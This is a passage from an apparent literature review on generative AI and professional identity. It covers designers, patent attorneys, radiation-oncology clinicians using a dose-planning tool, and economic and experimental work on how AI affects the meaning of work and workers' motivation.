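Writers in all four groups used AI least for the tasks in which they considered themselves expert. Designers made a similar distinction in *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work* (Dowsett, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on interviews about AI with 56 designers in the United Kingdom between November 2023 and March 2024. They worked in fields such as graphic, digital and motion design and had an average of 17 years' experience. Dowsett interviewed 44 of them again about a year later. He had been a designer and creative director for 15 years, which probably helped people to speak openly but may also have made him sympathetic to their view of the craft.

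Most of these designers saw their expertise as solving problems and having ideas more than producing the finished image. One compared having an idea to giving birth, and another called creativity "the DNA". Dowsett found something similar when he surveyed 209 creative workers in 2022, before ChatGPT. The more confident they were in their own creative ability, the less useful they found AI creativity tools, which was the opposite of what he had expected. They were most uncomfortable with AI producing original work.

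Generative AI disrupted this expertise by opening it to other people. Before, a client brought a problem to the designer, who might hire a copywriter or an illustrator but stayed in charge of the ideas. One director of user experience complained that clients can now generate a design themselves and arrive at the first meeting believing they already have the solution. A junior designer who had spent £45,000 on a design education worried about competing with people who had only learned to use the software. Dowsett calls this a "widening locus of creative expertise". Designers also benefited from this change, because they could do work that used to need a photographer or a copywriter.

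Dowsett groups the designers' responses into competing, cherry-picking and changing course. Designers who competed expected to get better results from AI than a novice could, because they knew what good design looked like. The writers, by contrast, saw the AI itself as their rival. Cherry-pickers gave AI the dull tasks but kept it away from the ones that defined them, and one junior designer would "probably quit" if AI's ideas were the only ones allowed. Those who changed course stressed empathy and their relationships with clients. One of them admitted that this relationship might be the only distinction left if clients could give a tool the same information. Dowsett does not count how many designers responded in each way. He quotes the same creative director as an example of both cherry-picking and changing course, so these are not three separate types of designer.

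In the second round of interviews, a year later, the designers were using AI much more, several of them every day. In the first round many had said that AI was not creative enough to do their core work. More of them now accepted that it could produce something usable, but they still felt that using it for ideas would deceive the client or deprive the designer of credit. Dowsett concludes that the closer AI comes to what designers see as their own expertise, the less willing they are to accept it. This is partly true by definition, because he identifies their "signature" tasks as the ones that satisfy them most and that they think AI does worst. The more informative finding is that designers kept AI away from these tasks even after some of their original reasons had weakened.

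Dowsett also argues that existing accounts of how people cope with identity threats fit generative AI poorly. A new version of the technology may arrive while designers are still judging whether AI threatens them, which is the first step in Petriglieri's account, and their response can be out of date before they complete it. For example, a designer who relies on making better images than AI may find within months that clients can't tell the difference. Designers also saw AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and one person could call it "incredibly exciting" and "slightly terrifying" in the same sentence.

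The objection seems right about the timing, but the older categories still describe much of what designers did. Calling AI's output a "horrible kitsch pastiche" disparages the source of a threat, and moving from making images to advising clients revises what the identity means. Some responses also lasted, as designers were still defending much the same tasks a year later.

### Authorship, distinctiveness and visible craft

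The designers mostly saw authorship as having had the idea. One said of an AI-generated result, "I can't take any credit for sticking the words at the beginning." Another was happy to get help with headlines but would be "offended" if she asked AI for a logo and it made one. Writers seem to have more ways to claim the work as their own, since a copywriter can let AI draft and still put effort into the voice, the story and the final edit. But the survey measured effort and satisfaction, not whether a text still felt like the writer's own.

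Both occupations try to stay distinctive by moving towards what they think AI does badly. The writers who resisted AI looked for subjects and audiences that it serves poorly, while designers appealed to taste, experience and knowing the client. Many designers who would not use AI for their own ideas still used it to write copy. One head of digital design asked ChatGPT for taglines when a briefing came in late and the copywriter was unavailable, and another designer felt "really guilty" about using it because she knew a lot of copywriters. The designers saw copywriting as outside their own work and could hand it to AI without losing any of their professional identity, but it may be the core of a copywriter's profession and income.

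One of the main strategies of writers who resisted AI was to make their craft visible. Those who embraced it did much of their work unseen, such as finding the right prompts and correcting the output. Some writers in the later survey were learning to hide the traces of AI. Designers worried that clients would think they had only pressed a button. One feared that if designers relied on AI too much, clients would notice and decide to make the designs themselves.

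How visible an AI tool is also affects whether designers feel they are cheating. They were much more comfortable with the AI functions inside Photoshop, which they had used for years, than with separate tools like ChatGPT or Midjourney. A creative director said a built-in function feels like part of the program and not like a cheat, even when it does something he would once have paid someone else to do. Some designers expected to use such functions in their core work as the functions improve.

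## Two workplaces that introduced AI: a patent law firm and a cancer service

Many of the designers could decide which tasks to keep away from AI, but in a firm or a hospital the employer often makes that choice. Ahuja, Pemer and Mastio (*AI and identity work*, 2026) studied patent attorneys while their firm was introducing an AI tool. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year with a different AI tool. The cancer specialists' tool predicts radiation doses and is not a chatbot, so their case is a comparison rather than direct evidence about generative AI. But like an engineer using a coding agent, the specialist receives a complete first attempt from the tool and has to decide whether it is good enough.

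### Three responses at a patent firm

A patent attorney turns an inventor's account of a device into a legal document whose claims define what competitors may not copy. The attorney finds the closest prior art, the existing patents most like the invention, and words the claims to cover as much as possible without covering what already exists. This takes technical knowledge and legal judgement.

Ahuja and colleagues interviewed 42 patent attorneys and specialist staff. In their abstract, they refer only to "a new AI tool", without explaining what it did or whether it was generative. Mastio and Ahuja (2019), in *‘What a feeling!’ AI and identity challenges of Patent Attorneys in Australia*, describe a tool that may come from an earlier stage of the same project. This AI-assisted visual framework helped attorneys at an Australian firm describe inventions and find the closest prior art. Six attorneys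 helped develop and test it between November 2017 and March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

This uncertainty limits what the case can show. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026), which Pemer co-wrote, distinguishes generative machine learning from machine learning that extracts information or makes predictions. An attorney who uses a search tool still writes the patent claims, but may only edit them when using a generative tool.

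The attorneys responded to the new tool in three ways, which Ahuja and colleagues call contesting, compromising and connecting. Contesting meant disputing how AI was changing perceptions of the attorneys' autonomy. Compromising meant trying to fit the tool into existing processes and practices. Connecting meant dealing with clients in new ways as the attorneys changed how they thought and worked.

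Trade publications suggest what provokes each response in the profession, though not in this firm. *The Ghost in the Patent*, an opinion piece in epi Information, a journal for European patent attorneys, warns of a "filled page problem", in which attorneys review and trim a probable draft when they should be constructing the best one. An attorney who objects for this reason is contesting a loss of autonomy, even if they remain free to change every word. Attorneys have to compromise because they can't simply adopt a tool as it comes. Under European guidelines, according to *AI Governance in Patent Attorney Practice*, from the international intellectual property association AIPPI, they should protect confidential material in their prompts and take account of clients' wishes. IPWatchdog's *Patent Law Firms Face the AI Squeeze as Clients Internalize More Work* (2026) reports that some companies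 wonder whether their own staff could use AI to do work they now send to outside attorneys. This gives attorneys a strong reason to connect by finding something new to offer clients.

Ahuja and colleagues found that three connected dimensions of identity (the individual, the organization and the profession) shaped how the attorneys responded, and that the attorneys went back and forth between the three responses. They conclude that this fragmented the attorneys' professional identity and that no revised, collective identity emerged. Earlier research, by contrast, often describes professionals who take up a technology and revise their old identity around it.

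In an invented example, an attorney tells the partners on Monday that only a person can judge what is new about an invention. On Tuesday the attorney lets the tool do the first search, because that is now part of the firm's procedure, and on Wednesday presents the result to a client as a faster service. Each of these actions is reasonable, but they suggest different ideas of what a patent attorney is for. If colleagues also switch between these ideas, the firm has no single new version of the job for anyone to adopt.

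Ahuja and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to characteristics of AI, which can automate a task, augment the person doing it, or both. This is plausible, because a tool that replaces one part of a job and improves another gives people no single change to adapt to. But the study took place when the firm was first introducing AI, and members of a profession may need years to agree on a new identity. The fragmentation could be an early stage in forming the revised identity that other researchers describe.

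Patent attorneys also had other reasons to be unsure of their professional identity. Mastio and Ahuja report that more than half of Australia's largest patent attorney firms listed on the stock exchange between 2014 and 2016, while attorneys faced growing pressure to be commercial and put clients first. Ahuja's staff page at the University of Technology Sydney summarises a 2020 study by Heizmann, Ahuja and Mastio of an Australian intellectual property firm. Its professionals could not reconcile market pressures with their established understanding of professional work, and they became stuck in denial, regression and projection. People at such a firm could have had a divided professional identity before AI arrived. Ahuja and colleagues had no comparison group of attorneys who faced the same market without the tool, so they can't show how much of the fragmentation AI caused.

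In the earlier tests of the AI framework, Mastio and Ahuja had attorneys analyse patent claims separately and then compare their results. The researchers were surprised to find that "feelings", a form of intuition, played an important role in how attorneys drafted. *Identities and Technology* (2020), a conference paper on AI in patent drafting at a large Australian firm, treats talk of feelings as identity work that helps attorneys feel relevant and cope with the disruption. Attorneys may also be describing a real intuition built up over years, and may mention it more often when someone is demonstrating a machine that lacks it.

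### The cancer service and its planning tool

The cancer specialists also valued their intuition, but after some months with AI they worried that they were losing it. They work in radiation oncology, a field that one doctor said has "no undo buttons", and they have to kill tumours with radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around them.

Radiation oncologists are the doctors who guide a patient's care, medical physicists fine-tune the machines, and dosimetrists draw up the plan that directs radiation at the tumour. To judge a plan, they look at its dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of the tumour or a healthy organ receives at least a given dose. The hospital system, which the researchers call Hospital Alpha, introduced a commercial product they call RadPlan, which predicts doses and generates an initial plan that clinicians can review and adjust.

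Ehsan and colleagues studied RadPlan's first 12 months of routine use at five sites in North America. They worked with 42 people: 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. They conducted 24 interviews, ran five workshops and observed 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while working. Many clinicians thought AI would sideline or replace them, and at first they saw the researchers as its representatives. The researchers advised on AI projects for months, with nothing in return, before people trusted them. This probably made the clinicians more candid, but it also means the researchers were closely involved in the service they were assessing. They later designed the intervention as well.

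### From faster plans to fear of becoming a bystander

The introduction of AI looked like a success, and one administrator called the numbers "gold." Planning became 15% faster, the dose-volume histograms improved slightly and clinicians reported more confidence.

By about the third month, some clinicians were uneasy. The researchers saw that one dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. She said that she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering" and that it was tempting just to accept the AI's plan. The plans' quality stayed within acceptable bounds. Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic" because the hospital's usual measures did not detect them.

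Even sceptics thought it reasonable to trust the AI and move faster with simple tumours and standard protocols, but staff were more careful with rare or complicated cases. One senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt safe relying on the AI in complex cases too. Meanwhile, an oncologist with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan, but this now happened less often. An experienced physicist found that the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right, even when they weren't perfect.

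From about the sixth month, the complaints became more concrete. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. One physicist sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI, which suggests that his self-efficacy had suffered as well as his speed.

At first, staff called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers", and oncologists spoke of ending up as bystanders in their own practice. In Petriglieri's terms, they feared harm to the practice of their identity because they would no longer do the work that made them experts. They also feared harm to its value because administrators might see them as expensive supervisors for a machine.

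The clinicians seem to have feared both losing their jobs and losing their expertise, even if the loss of expertise troubled them more. Ehsan and colleagues say the clinicians feared being "hollowed out", still employed in a job that meant less, rather than being replaced. That would be identity threat without job insecurity. But some participants talked about cuts in headcount, and one team used records of the AI's mistakes to argue against a staff reduction.

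### What the year's evidence can support

The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this sequence than for the first.

| Reported change | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 15% faster | First months | Performance figures |
| Slightly better dose-volume histograms | First months | Performance figures, size of improvement not given |
| Fewer alternative plans | First months | Observation of one dosimetrist, who agreed in an interview, and similar reports about others |
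| Duller intuition | From about month 3 | Clinicians' own accounts |
| Slower planning by hand | By month 9 | Accounts of at least three dosimetrists and one informal exercise |
| Fear of becoming a bystander | Mostly towards the end of the year | Clinicians' own accounts |

The study came closest to testing skill in an informal workshop exercise, when the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They finished, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. Ehsan and colleagues report no times from the workshop or from before RadPlan, and the dosimetrists may have been slower for other reasons, such as working in front of colleagues and researchers.

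One dosimetrist said she had become slower and would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan. She may have become slower, but the hospital was also treating more patients because planning was faster. Even someone whose skills had not declined would find the larger caseload hard to manage without the tool.

The order of events is also less certain than it looks, because each of the 24 interviews was with a different person. Eight took place in months 2 and 3, ten in months 5 to 7, and six in months 10 and 11. The later interviewees may have been gloomier to begin with, or may have picked up the idea of "rust" from colleagues who used the word in workshops. The researchers also based the three stages partly on participants' drawings, which participants helped arrange into a single comic strip with a coherent story. Several people may have lived through that whole story, but the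 study did not follow any one person through it.

No comparison group worked without RadPlan, so even the 15% could partly reflect another change that year. The self-reports still deserve some weight, because experts have little reason to tell colleagues and researchers that they are getting worse at their jobs, and dosimetrists are well placed to notice when a familiar task takes longer. They are less able to judge how much longer it takes, or whether patients would be worse off.

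A better test would time clinicians working without AI on comparable cases, before the tool arrived and again a year later. Specialists would rate the plans without knowing who made them or when, and the same test would be run at a hospital without the tool. Ehsan and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study at several centres in which endoscopists became worse at working without AI after using it for colonoscopies. That is more direct evidence of skill loss, though again the AI was not a chatbot. Anthropic's trial with junior engineers measured how much people learned in one session, not whether experts lost skills they had used for years. Studies measuring that loss over months of generative AI use seem to be missing.

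Some clinicians had already started to protect their skills. One made a plan without the AI every week as a way of "sharpening the blade". A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output, and the closest guess won a coffee. This seems a clever way to practise, because everyone has to form a judgement before seeing the output. But these were individual habits, and most people did nothing similar.

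### A display of who decided what, when and why

Staff asked for help understanding the AI's suggestions and judging when to rely on them, so the researchers added a display to RadPlan that shows what colleagues did with the suggestions and why. This approach, which they call Social Transparency, does not try to explain the algorithm.

The team first made simple mock-ups with invented cases. At a workshop in month 3, participants marked which events the display should record, how it should present colleagues' reasons, and where it should go to avoid crowding the planning screen. The finished version put the AI's dose predictions on the left and the history of decisions on the right, showing who had acted, what they had done, when, and why.

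Such a record could easily become a way to monitor staff. The team therefore made it visible to clinicians but not to management, let people mask their names, and kept the data out of performance measurement. Clinicians considered this "safe enough". Clinicians might also have started to copy one another instead of the AI. The researchers report that a culture of pushing back was enough to prevent this, but they did not test this claim.

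Suppose a dosimetrist is planning treatment for a patient from abroad. RadPlan proposes a plan that is good by the usual measures, but its data do not include the patient's visa. The dosimetrist sees in the history of a similar case that an oncologist changed the AI's plan because the patient's visa limited when treatment could take place. The dosimetrist therefore asks about this patient's visa before approving the plan. The study gives visa constraints as an example of information unavailable to the AI, but the rest of this case is invented.

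Clinicians said they had tended simply to trust the AI or not, but the display made them think more about which cases it handled badly. Watching colleagues override the AI made some realise they were approving plans too quickly, and some said studying how others handled hard cases had sharpened their manual skills. The display could also restore some pride. A physicist enjoyed watching the AI "mess up" and colleagues fix its mistakes, because this reassured him that he was still needed.

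Like most of the evidence about the decline, these are reports of how people felt. The researchers logged how staff used RadPlan but give no figures for whether approvals became slower or overrides more common after the display was introduced. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed. That suggests the clinicians were still checking carefully, at least in those cases, but there is no figure from an earlier month to compare it with.

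The display clearly did not stop the sequence. It had been in use for several weeks by the third workshop, which the article places in month 5 in one passage and month 6 in another. The dosimetrists' accounts of lost skill came later, as did most of the talk about babysitters and bystanders. The display may have slowed the decline, or it may have made people more aware of a decline that was happening anyway and so more likely to report it. Nobody can tell without a comparison group of clinicians who used RadPlan but not the display. Reading about how a colleague corrected a plan is useful, but it doesn't give clinicians practice in making plans. Ehsan and colleagues say that the display could not address the root causes.

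The records also had an unplanned use. Management could not see them, but clinicians could choose to share what was in them, and one participant used them as evidence when administrators asked whether the service needed two physicists per shift. This use may have protected jobs and standing better than it protected skill. It also gives clinicians an incentive to collect examples of the AI failing, which may leave them with too low an opinion of the tool.

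### The framework built with the clinicians

Because the display was not enough, Ehsan and colleagues spent much of the last three workshops developing a broader set of practices with the participants, which they call a framework for "dignified" human-AI interaction. It has nine questions, three each for workers, developers and the organization. Workers ask which skills are likely to fade and how to keep them sharp. Developers ask how the system will show its uncertainties, and the organization asks how staff can override the AI without being penalised.

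The questions are meant to build a routine of noticing a problem, containing it and recovering from it. For example, if a clinician approves a borderline plan with one click, a red dot appears and prompts a colleague to review the plan without the AI, and the clinicians record their reasons. Other proposals were to list the decisions that the hospital should never automate and to use some of the time the tool had saved for monthly practice in planning without AI.

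That last proposal is the most likely to preserve skill, but it is also the one employers are most likely to resist. When a physicist asked for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another said the board wanted a 20% jump in productivity. Participants who thought a direct confrontation would fail suggested presenting skill practice as quality improvement. One oncologist already recorded a weekly manual session as quality assurance for the AI.

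To evaluate the framework, the researchers held two more workshops, one with seven people from healthcare who were new to the study and one with ten people from software, including five developers and two engineering managers. Each group wrote a scenario and worked through it using the questions. The healthcare group imagined a senior doctor who clicked through plans "like email" and a junior dosimetrist who had stopped making alternatives. The software group imagined billing code that passed its tests but rounded pennies the wrong way. Engineers who review an agent's work worry about similar errors.

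Participants found the framework practical and said it gave them words for something they had felt but couldn't explain to management. The sessions show that people in two occupations can understand the questions and use them to make a plan, but not that the plan works. The doctor who says "I feel like a doctor again" is a character in the scenario, describing an imagined result. Ehsan and colleagues rightly propose, as a next step, comparing teams that use the framework with teams that don't and tracking their skills and decisions over time.

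The participants doubted that the new habits would last. A physicist said the framework had to be part of existing workflows "or it dies", and the group suggested adding completed practice sessions to the quality dashboards. That could keep the practice going but also weaken the protection that made the original display acceptable. A record of who approves plans too quickly or has missed a practice session is very close to a performance measure.

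### Discretion, responsibility and clients

The clinicians could adjust or reject any plan, but some did so less as the months went by. The AI had already produced a decent plan, so questioning it took extra effort. Attorneys at the patent firm were arguing about their autonomy while the tool was still new. The clinicians didn't push back when RadPlan was introduced, although many distrusted AI, and their strongest worries came later. A quiet introduction therefore doesn't prove that nobody's professional identity is at risk. The open disputes at the patent firm may even have been healthier, though the two studies can't establish that.

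In the early tests, the patent attorneys could also point to their intuition as something that made them relevant, whereas the clinicians had relied on RadPlan long enough to wonder whether they still had theirs. If a profession bases its identity on judgement that people keep only by practising, defending that judgement in words will not be enough. The attorneys might also have begun to doubt their intuition after a year with a tool that drafted for them.

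Responsibility for mistakes is clearer in patent work than at the hospital. AIPPI explains that under US guidance, a practitioner who signs or files a document remains responsible for its contents, and relying on a machine does not replace reasonable inquiry. This protects the attorney's standing as the person whose judgement counts. But when attorneys use a generative tool, it could also leave them answerable for text they did not write, which was one of the Danish engineers' complaints. At the hospital, a physicist asked who would be legally responsible if the AI failed, and an administrator replied that anyone held responsible needed the power to veto the AI without retaliation. The framework includes the question but leaves each hospital to answer it.

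The two workplaces differ most in who can take the work away. A patent attorney's clients may buy an AI tool themselves and, as IPWatchdog describes, ask outside lawyers only for targeted support. Connecting with clients in new ways can therefore give an attorney a new source of pride and protect the firm's income. Cancer patients can't plan their own radiation, and the clinicians rarely described patients' respect as being at stake. The clinicians worried about what administrators would think of them, but they often explained why they were still needed by describing a patient's case, such as the palliative one in which the senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan.

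## An economic model of work that a machine could do

The cancer clinicians began to fear for their expertise after months of working with an AI. *Replaceable but Employed*, a July 2026 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that a machine can make work worse even for people who never use it. In its mathematical model of jobs, workers value two things besides pay: producing something useful, and knowing that it depends on their own contribution. A machine that could credibly replace them weakens the second, even if the firm keeps them on.

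Suppose a developer shows at a conference that its model can do the complex loan analyses that the consultant at the bank is proud of. The bank doesn't buy the model or change anything, so the consultant still judges the same files, and the analyses are as useful as before. But the consultant now knows the bank could get them from a machine. In Petriglieri's terms, this could harm the value of the consultant's identity while leaving its practice intact.

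### Who bears the loss

Economists often treat a pleasant feature of a job as a kind of pay, because some people will accept a lower wage to have it. If the feature disappears, the employer may have to pay more to keep those workers. In Gans's model, full wage adjustment means higher pay makes up for all the meaning that workers lose. If pay rises by less than that, workers bear the rest of the loss.

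A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates this. The symbols are not Gans's. Let *V* be what the job must be worth to the consultant, *w* the wage, *u* the value to the consultant of doing useful work, and *d* the value of knowing that the work depends on them. The wage that makes the job just worth taking is then

*w* = *V* − *u* − *d*

If *V* is 100, *u* is 5 and *d* is 10, the job offers 15 in meaning and the wage is 85. The demonstration reduces *d* to zero, so meaning falls from 15 to 5. This loss, *L*, is 10. If the employer makes up a share *a* of it, the wage rises by *aL* and the consultant bears the remaining (1 − *a*)*L*.

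| | Before the demonstration | After, full adjustment (*a* = 1) | After, half adjustment (*a* = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| What the job is worth to the consultant | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Consultant's loss | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Employer's extra cost | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, a consultant who requires 100 stays in a job worth 95, which makes sense only if leaving is costly, for example because it means a job search or the loss of seniority. If leaving would cost 8, the consultant will accept a loss of 5 but not one of 10. A new recruit has nothing to lose by going elsewhere and would still ask for 95 in wages. The loss would therefore fall mainly on people who have built a career at one employer, who may also define themselves most by the work.

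### How a demonstration can pay for itself

Gans calls a further effect of the demonstration a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. Here a developer lowers the value of human work by showing its machine in public, and this can create demand for the machine.

Suppose the machine's analyses are as good as the consultant's, so the bank chooses the cheaper option. Before the demonstration, the consultant costs 85 and the developer can charge at most 85. If wages adjust fully afterwards, the consultant costs 95 and the developer can charge almost 95, even though the machine is no better than before.

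This can make a wasteful machine profitable. Suppose building and running it costs the developer 90 for each consultant it replaces. Nobody would have bought it when a consultant cost 85. After the demonstration, the developer can sell it for just under 95, for a profit of nearly 5. The bank pays about 10 more than before for the same analyses, while the consultant moves to another job worth 100 and is no worse off. Together, the developer, bank and consultant lose 5, the difference between the machine's cost and the consultant's old cost.

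With half adjustment, the consultant costs only 90, so the developer makes no profit and has no reason to sell. The consultant keeps the job but bears a loss of 5. In this example, a raise that fully compensates people for lost meaning also makes them easier to replace, so a union might regret winning one.

The developer's gain also depends on how much competition it faces. If several firms could supply the same machine at a cost of 90, they would bid the price down towards 90, and the firm that had paid for the demonstration would gain little from it. The bank would still pay more than the original 85.

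Gans distinguishes a machine's technical quality from its salience, meaning how aware people are of it. Better quality improves output, but greater salience alone only weakens human work. If an improved machine caught bad loans that the consultant misses, and this was worth 8 to the bank, the developer could charge 8 more and the bank would get that value in return. Advertising the unimproved machine could also raise its price, but only by making consultants feel less necessary.

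A machine's quality and its salience to workers are hard to separate in practice, because better machines attract more attention and workers may learn how good a machine is only through publicity. The distinction is still useful to an employer, because a manager who tells staff every week that AI could do their jobs increases that salience and may raise the firm's wage bill without getting any more work done.

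The example also suggests that developers gain most by demonstrating machines on tasks that mean a lot to people, since those tasks have the most meaning to lose. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. This is consistent with the example, but a simpler explanation is that many people enjoy writing and coming up with ideas, and language models are good at both.

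### What people say they would need to give up work

Gans's first assumption is that people value work for more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford. Jacobs mainly warns that a basic income might not make up for what people lose when AI takes their jobs, a conclusion that doesn't obviously serve an AI company's interests.

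A third of the workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, because it gave them purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society. Another 26% valued it mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for recognition and prestige. These shares were similar for high and low earners and for white- and blue-collar workers.

Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income would persuade people to quit. Most would quit for an income equal to their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. The median income needed was 80% of salary among those who valued the work for its own sake and 70% among those who worked mainly for money. After adjustment for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six when the estimate accounted for people who refused every offer.

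The survey supports the assumption that workers care about more than pay, but it does not distinguish between Gans's two sources of meaning. A nurse who values contributing to society may care that patients recover, or that they recover because of her. Only the second satisfaction is at risk when a machine could do her job as well as she does.

People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would quit for less money. The amount fell by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat, and it fell most among those who valued work for its own sake or for the company. This result bears more directly on the model, because people should need less money to give up a job if the prospect of automation makes it less meaningful.

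Job insecurity could produce much the same pattern, since people who expect to lose their jobs soon have good reason to take a guaranteed income, whatever their work means to them. This does not obviously explain why the drop was steeper in some groups, although people who value work for its own sake also asked for more to begin with, which left more room for a drop. Jacobs points out that the survey cannot establish the direction of the relationship, because pessimistic people might both expect automation and accept a lower income.

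### The price of meaning

The worked example also assumes that people ask for noticeably more pay when their work loses meaning. In *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) asked representative samples of Dutch and German adults for the lowest wage they would accept for various jobs, and varied how much each job benefited other people. On average, Dutch respondents would accept 5.5% less for a more beneficial job, and German respondents 2.3% less. Fewer than half of the respondents accounted for the whole effect. About 20% wanted more pay when the job did more good, which De Schouwer and colleagues connect with the idea that it is fair for workers to share in the gain when their work is worth more to others.

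The invented numbers look high by this standard, since the consultant's lost meaning of 10 is about 12% of a wage of 85. But the Dutch and German figures estimate the monetary value of benefiting others, which corresponds to *u* in the example, while the demonstration affects *d*. The size of the whole effect depends on *d*, and there seems to be no good estimate of it.

Beliefs about fair pay could also lead workers to behave differently than the model predicts. Someone who thinks a more valuable contribution deserves higher pay might accept that a replaceable one deserves less. They would feel the loss of meaning but not ask for compensation, so the demonstration would not raise the price of the machine.

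Higher pay may also be unable to make up for some losses. *What if people value their work mattering?* uses a separate toy model in which people care directly about their marginal product, the amount their labour adds to total output. If people benefit much less from wealth when their work does not matter, even "unimaginable riches" may not compensate them. A wage subsidy would not help either, because it raises their income without raising their contribution. Full adjustment would be impossible for these workers. The paper presents this result as a theoretical possibility, not an estimate.

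A reader of that post asked whether experts would want to ban an AI that already solved all the problems in their field, so that people had to come to them, probably at greater expense. The economist conceded that a ban would be hard to justify for a single field, and was more worried about a world with no interesting problems left for anyone. The same objection applies to counting the bank consultant's lost meaning as a social cost. Doing so treats the satisfaction of being indispensable like any other benefit, although it exists only because the bank has no other way to get its loans analysed.

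### A slogan labelled as AI-made

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues (2026) that tested whether AI affects how meaningful people find a task even when they do not use it. The researchers ran the experiment in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. They asked participants to help with a campaign to get people to drink more water. On average, participants rated the task's meaningfulness at about 5 out of 7.

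Everyone then judged the same three slogans. A random half read that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half read that AI marketing software had. Participants rated again how meaningful the task was and could propose their own slogan. The researchers used these optional proposals as a measure of effort.

The AI label made the task less meaningful to participants by about 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. It also lowered the share who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points, a relative drop of about 13%, given that 26% of all participants offered one. Unlike Jacobs's survey, the experiment can show that the label caused these differences.

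It is less clear that Gans's mechanism was responsible. His model requires the machine to be a credible alternative to the worker, but people who saw the AI label rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive, and trusted AI less to write good ones. If they thought the machine had done a poor job, they should have felt more useful, not less. Perhaps a task seems less important once someone has given it to a machine, however well the machine does it.

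The comparison group is also a problem because its participants read that a professional had already written the slogans, so they were hardly essential either. The experiment therefore compares being made unnecessary by AI with being made unnecessary by a professional, whereas Gans compares a worker before and after a machine could take over. Participants were also not doing their own jobs, earning a wage for the work or working with the AI. Working with AI can affect people differently from reading a label.

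The drop in effort suggests that the employer can lose as well as the consultant, which the worked example leaves out. If the employer leaves the wage at 85 and the consultant then stops volunteering ideas, the employer gets less for the same money. Brookings advises employers to make individual contributions visible and to give people meaningful responsibility for the final output, but the experiment did not test either measure.

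### What would refute the model

The model would matter much less if meaning recovered once people got used to the machine. In the example, *d* might return to 10 after a year, as the consultant stops thinking about the demonstration or finds other reasons to feel necessary. The wage could then fall back to 85, and a developer with costs of 90 would have only that year to sell.

The label experiment measured a reaction within a single survey, and Jacobs's published results do not follow the same people over time. The designers in Dowsett's study were still protecting their core tasks after a year, and the cancer clinicians grew more worried as the months passed, which suggests that people do not always get used to AI. But both groups were using it, so we cannot separate the effect of knowing that a machine could do the work from the effect of letting it do some.

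A better test would survey workers before and after a striking public demonstration that a machine could do their job, at employers that had not bought the machine. Researchers would ask how meaningful the workers found their work and what pay they would accept for the same job. They would also ask these questions of workers in a similar occupation that no machine could yet do. If the first group reported no lasting loss of meaning, or reported one but asked for no more pay, the model would be wrong on that point.

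Actual wages would be a poor guide to what workers feel, because a machine on the market also competes with them. A bank that can rent a machine for 80 will not pay a consultant 95, however little meaning is left in the job. Wages could therefore fall even if Gans is right about workers' feelings.

Researchers could also compare the machine with a human rival. Most employees already know that somebody else could do their job, and many still find it meaningful. If consultants felt just as diminished on learning that the bank could easily hire an equally good colleague, the harm would come from being replaceable at all. If only the machine had this effect, the model would need an explanation for the difference. One possible reason is that a bank that hires another consultant still depends on consultants, while a machine could make the whole occupation unnecessary.

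## Experiments on who does which part of the task

Unlike the people who judged slogans labelled as AI-made, some participants in four experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used generative AI themselves. The experiments gave more than 3,500 people ordinary office work, such as writing Facebook posts, emails and a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for one task and did the next alone, while others did both unaided (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). The researchers asked those who had used AI how they felt when they had to do without it. Their Harvard Business Review article, *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, summarises the results.

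AI improved people's work, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. But when people moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (how interesting and enjoyable they found the work) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), the better performance did not carry over to the unaided task, and some AI users did slightly worse on it than people who had never had the tool.

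Participants felt less in control while working with AI and more in control once they were alone again, yet their motivation fell. This is surprising because self-determination theory holds that autonomy supports motivation. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes away the demanding parts that make a task stimulating. That explains why a task done with AI might be dull, but it explains less well why the next task, done alone, would also be dull. A simpler explanation is that writing on your own feels like more of a chore right after AI has done it for you.

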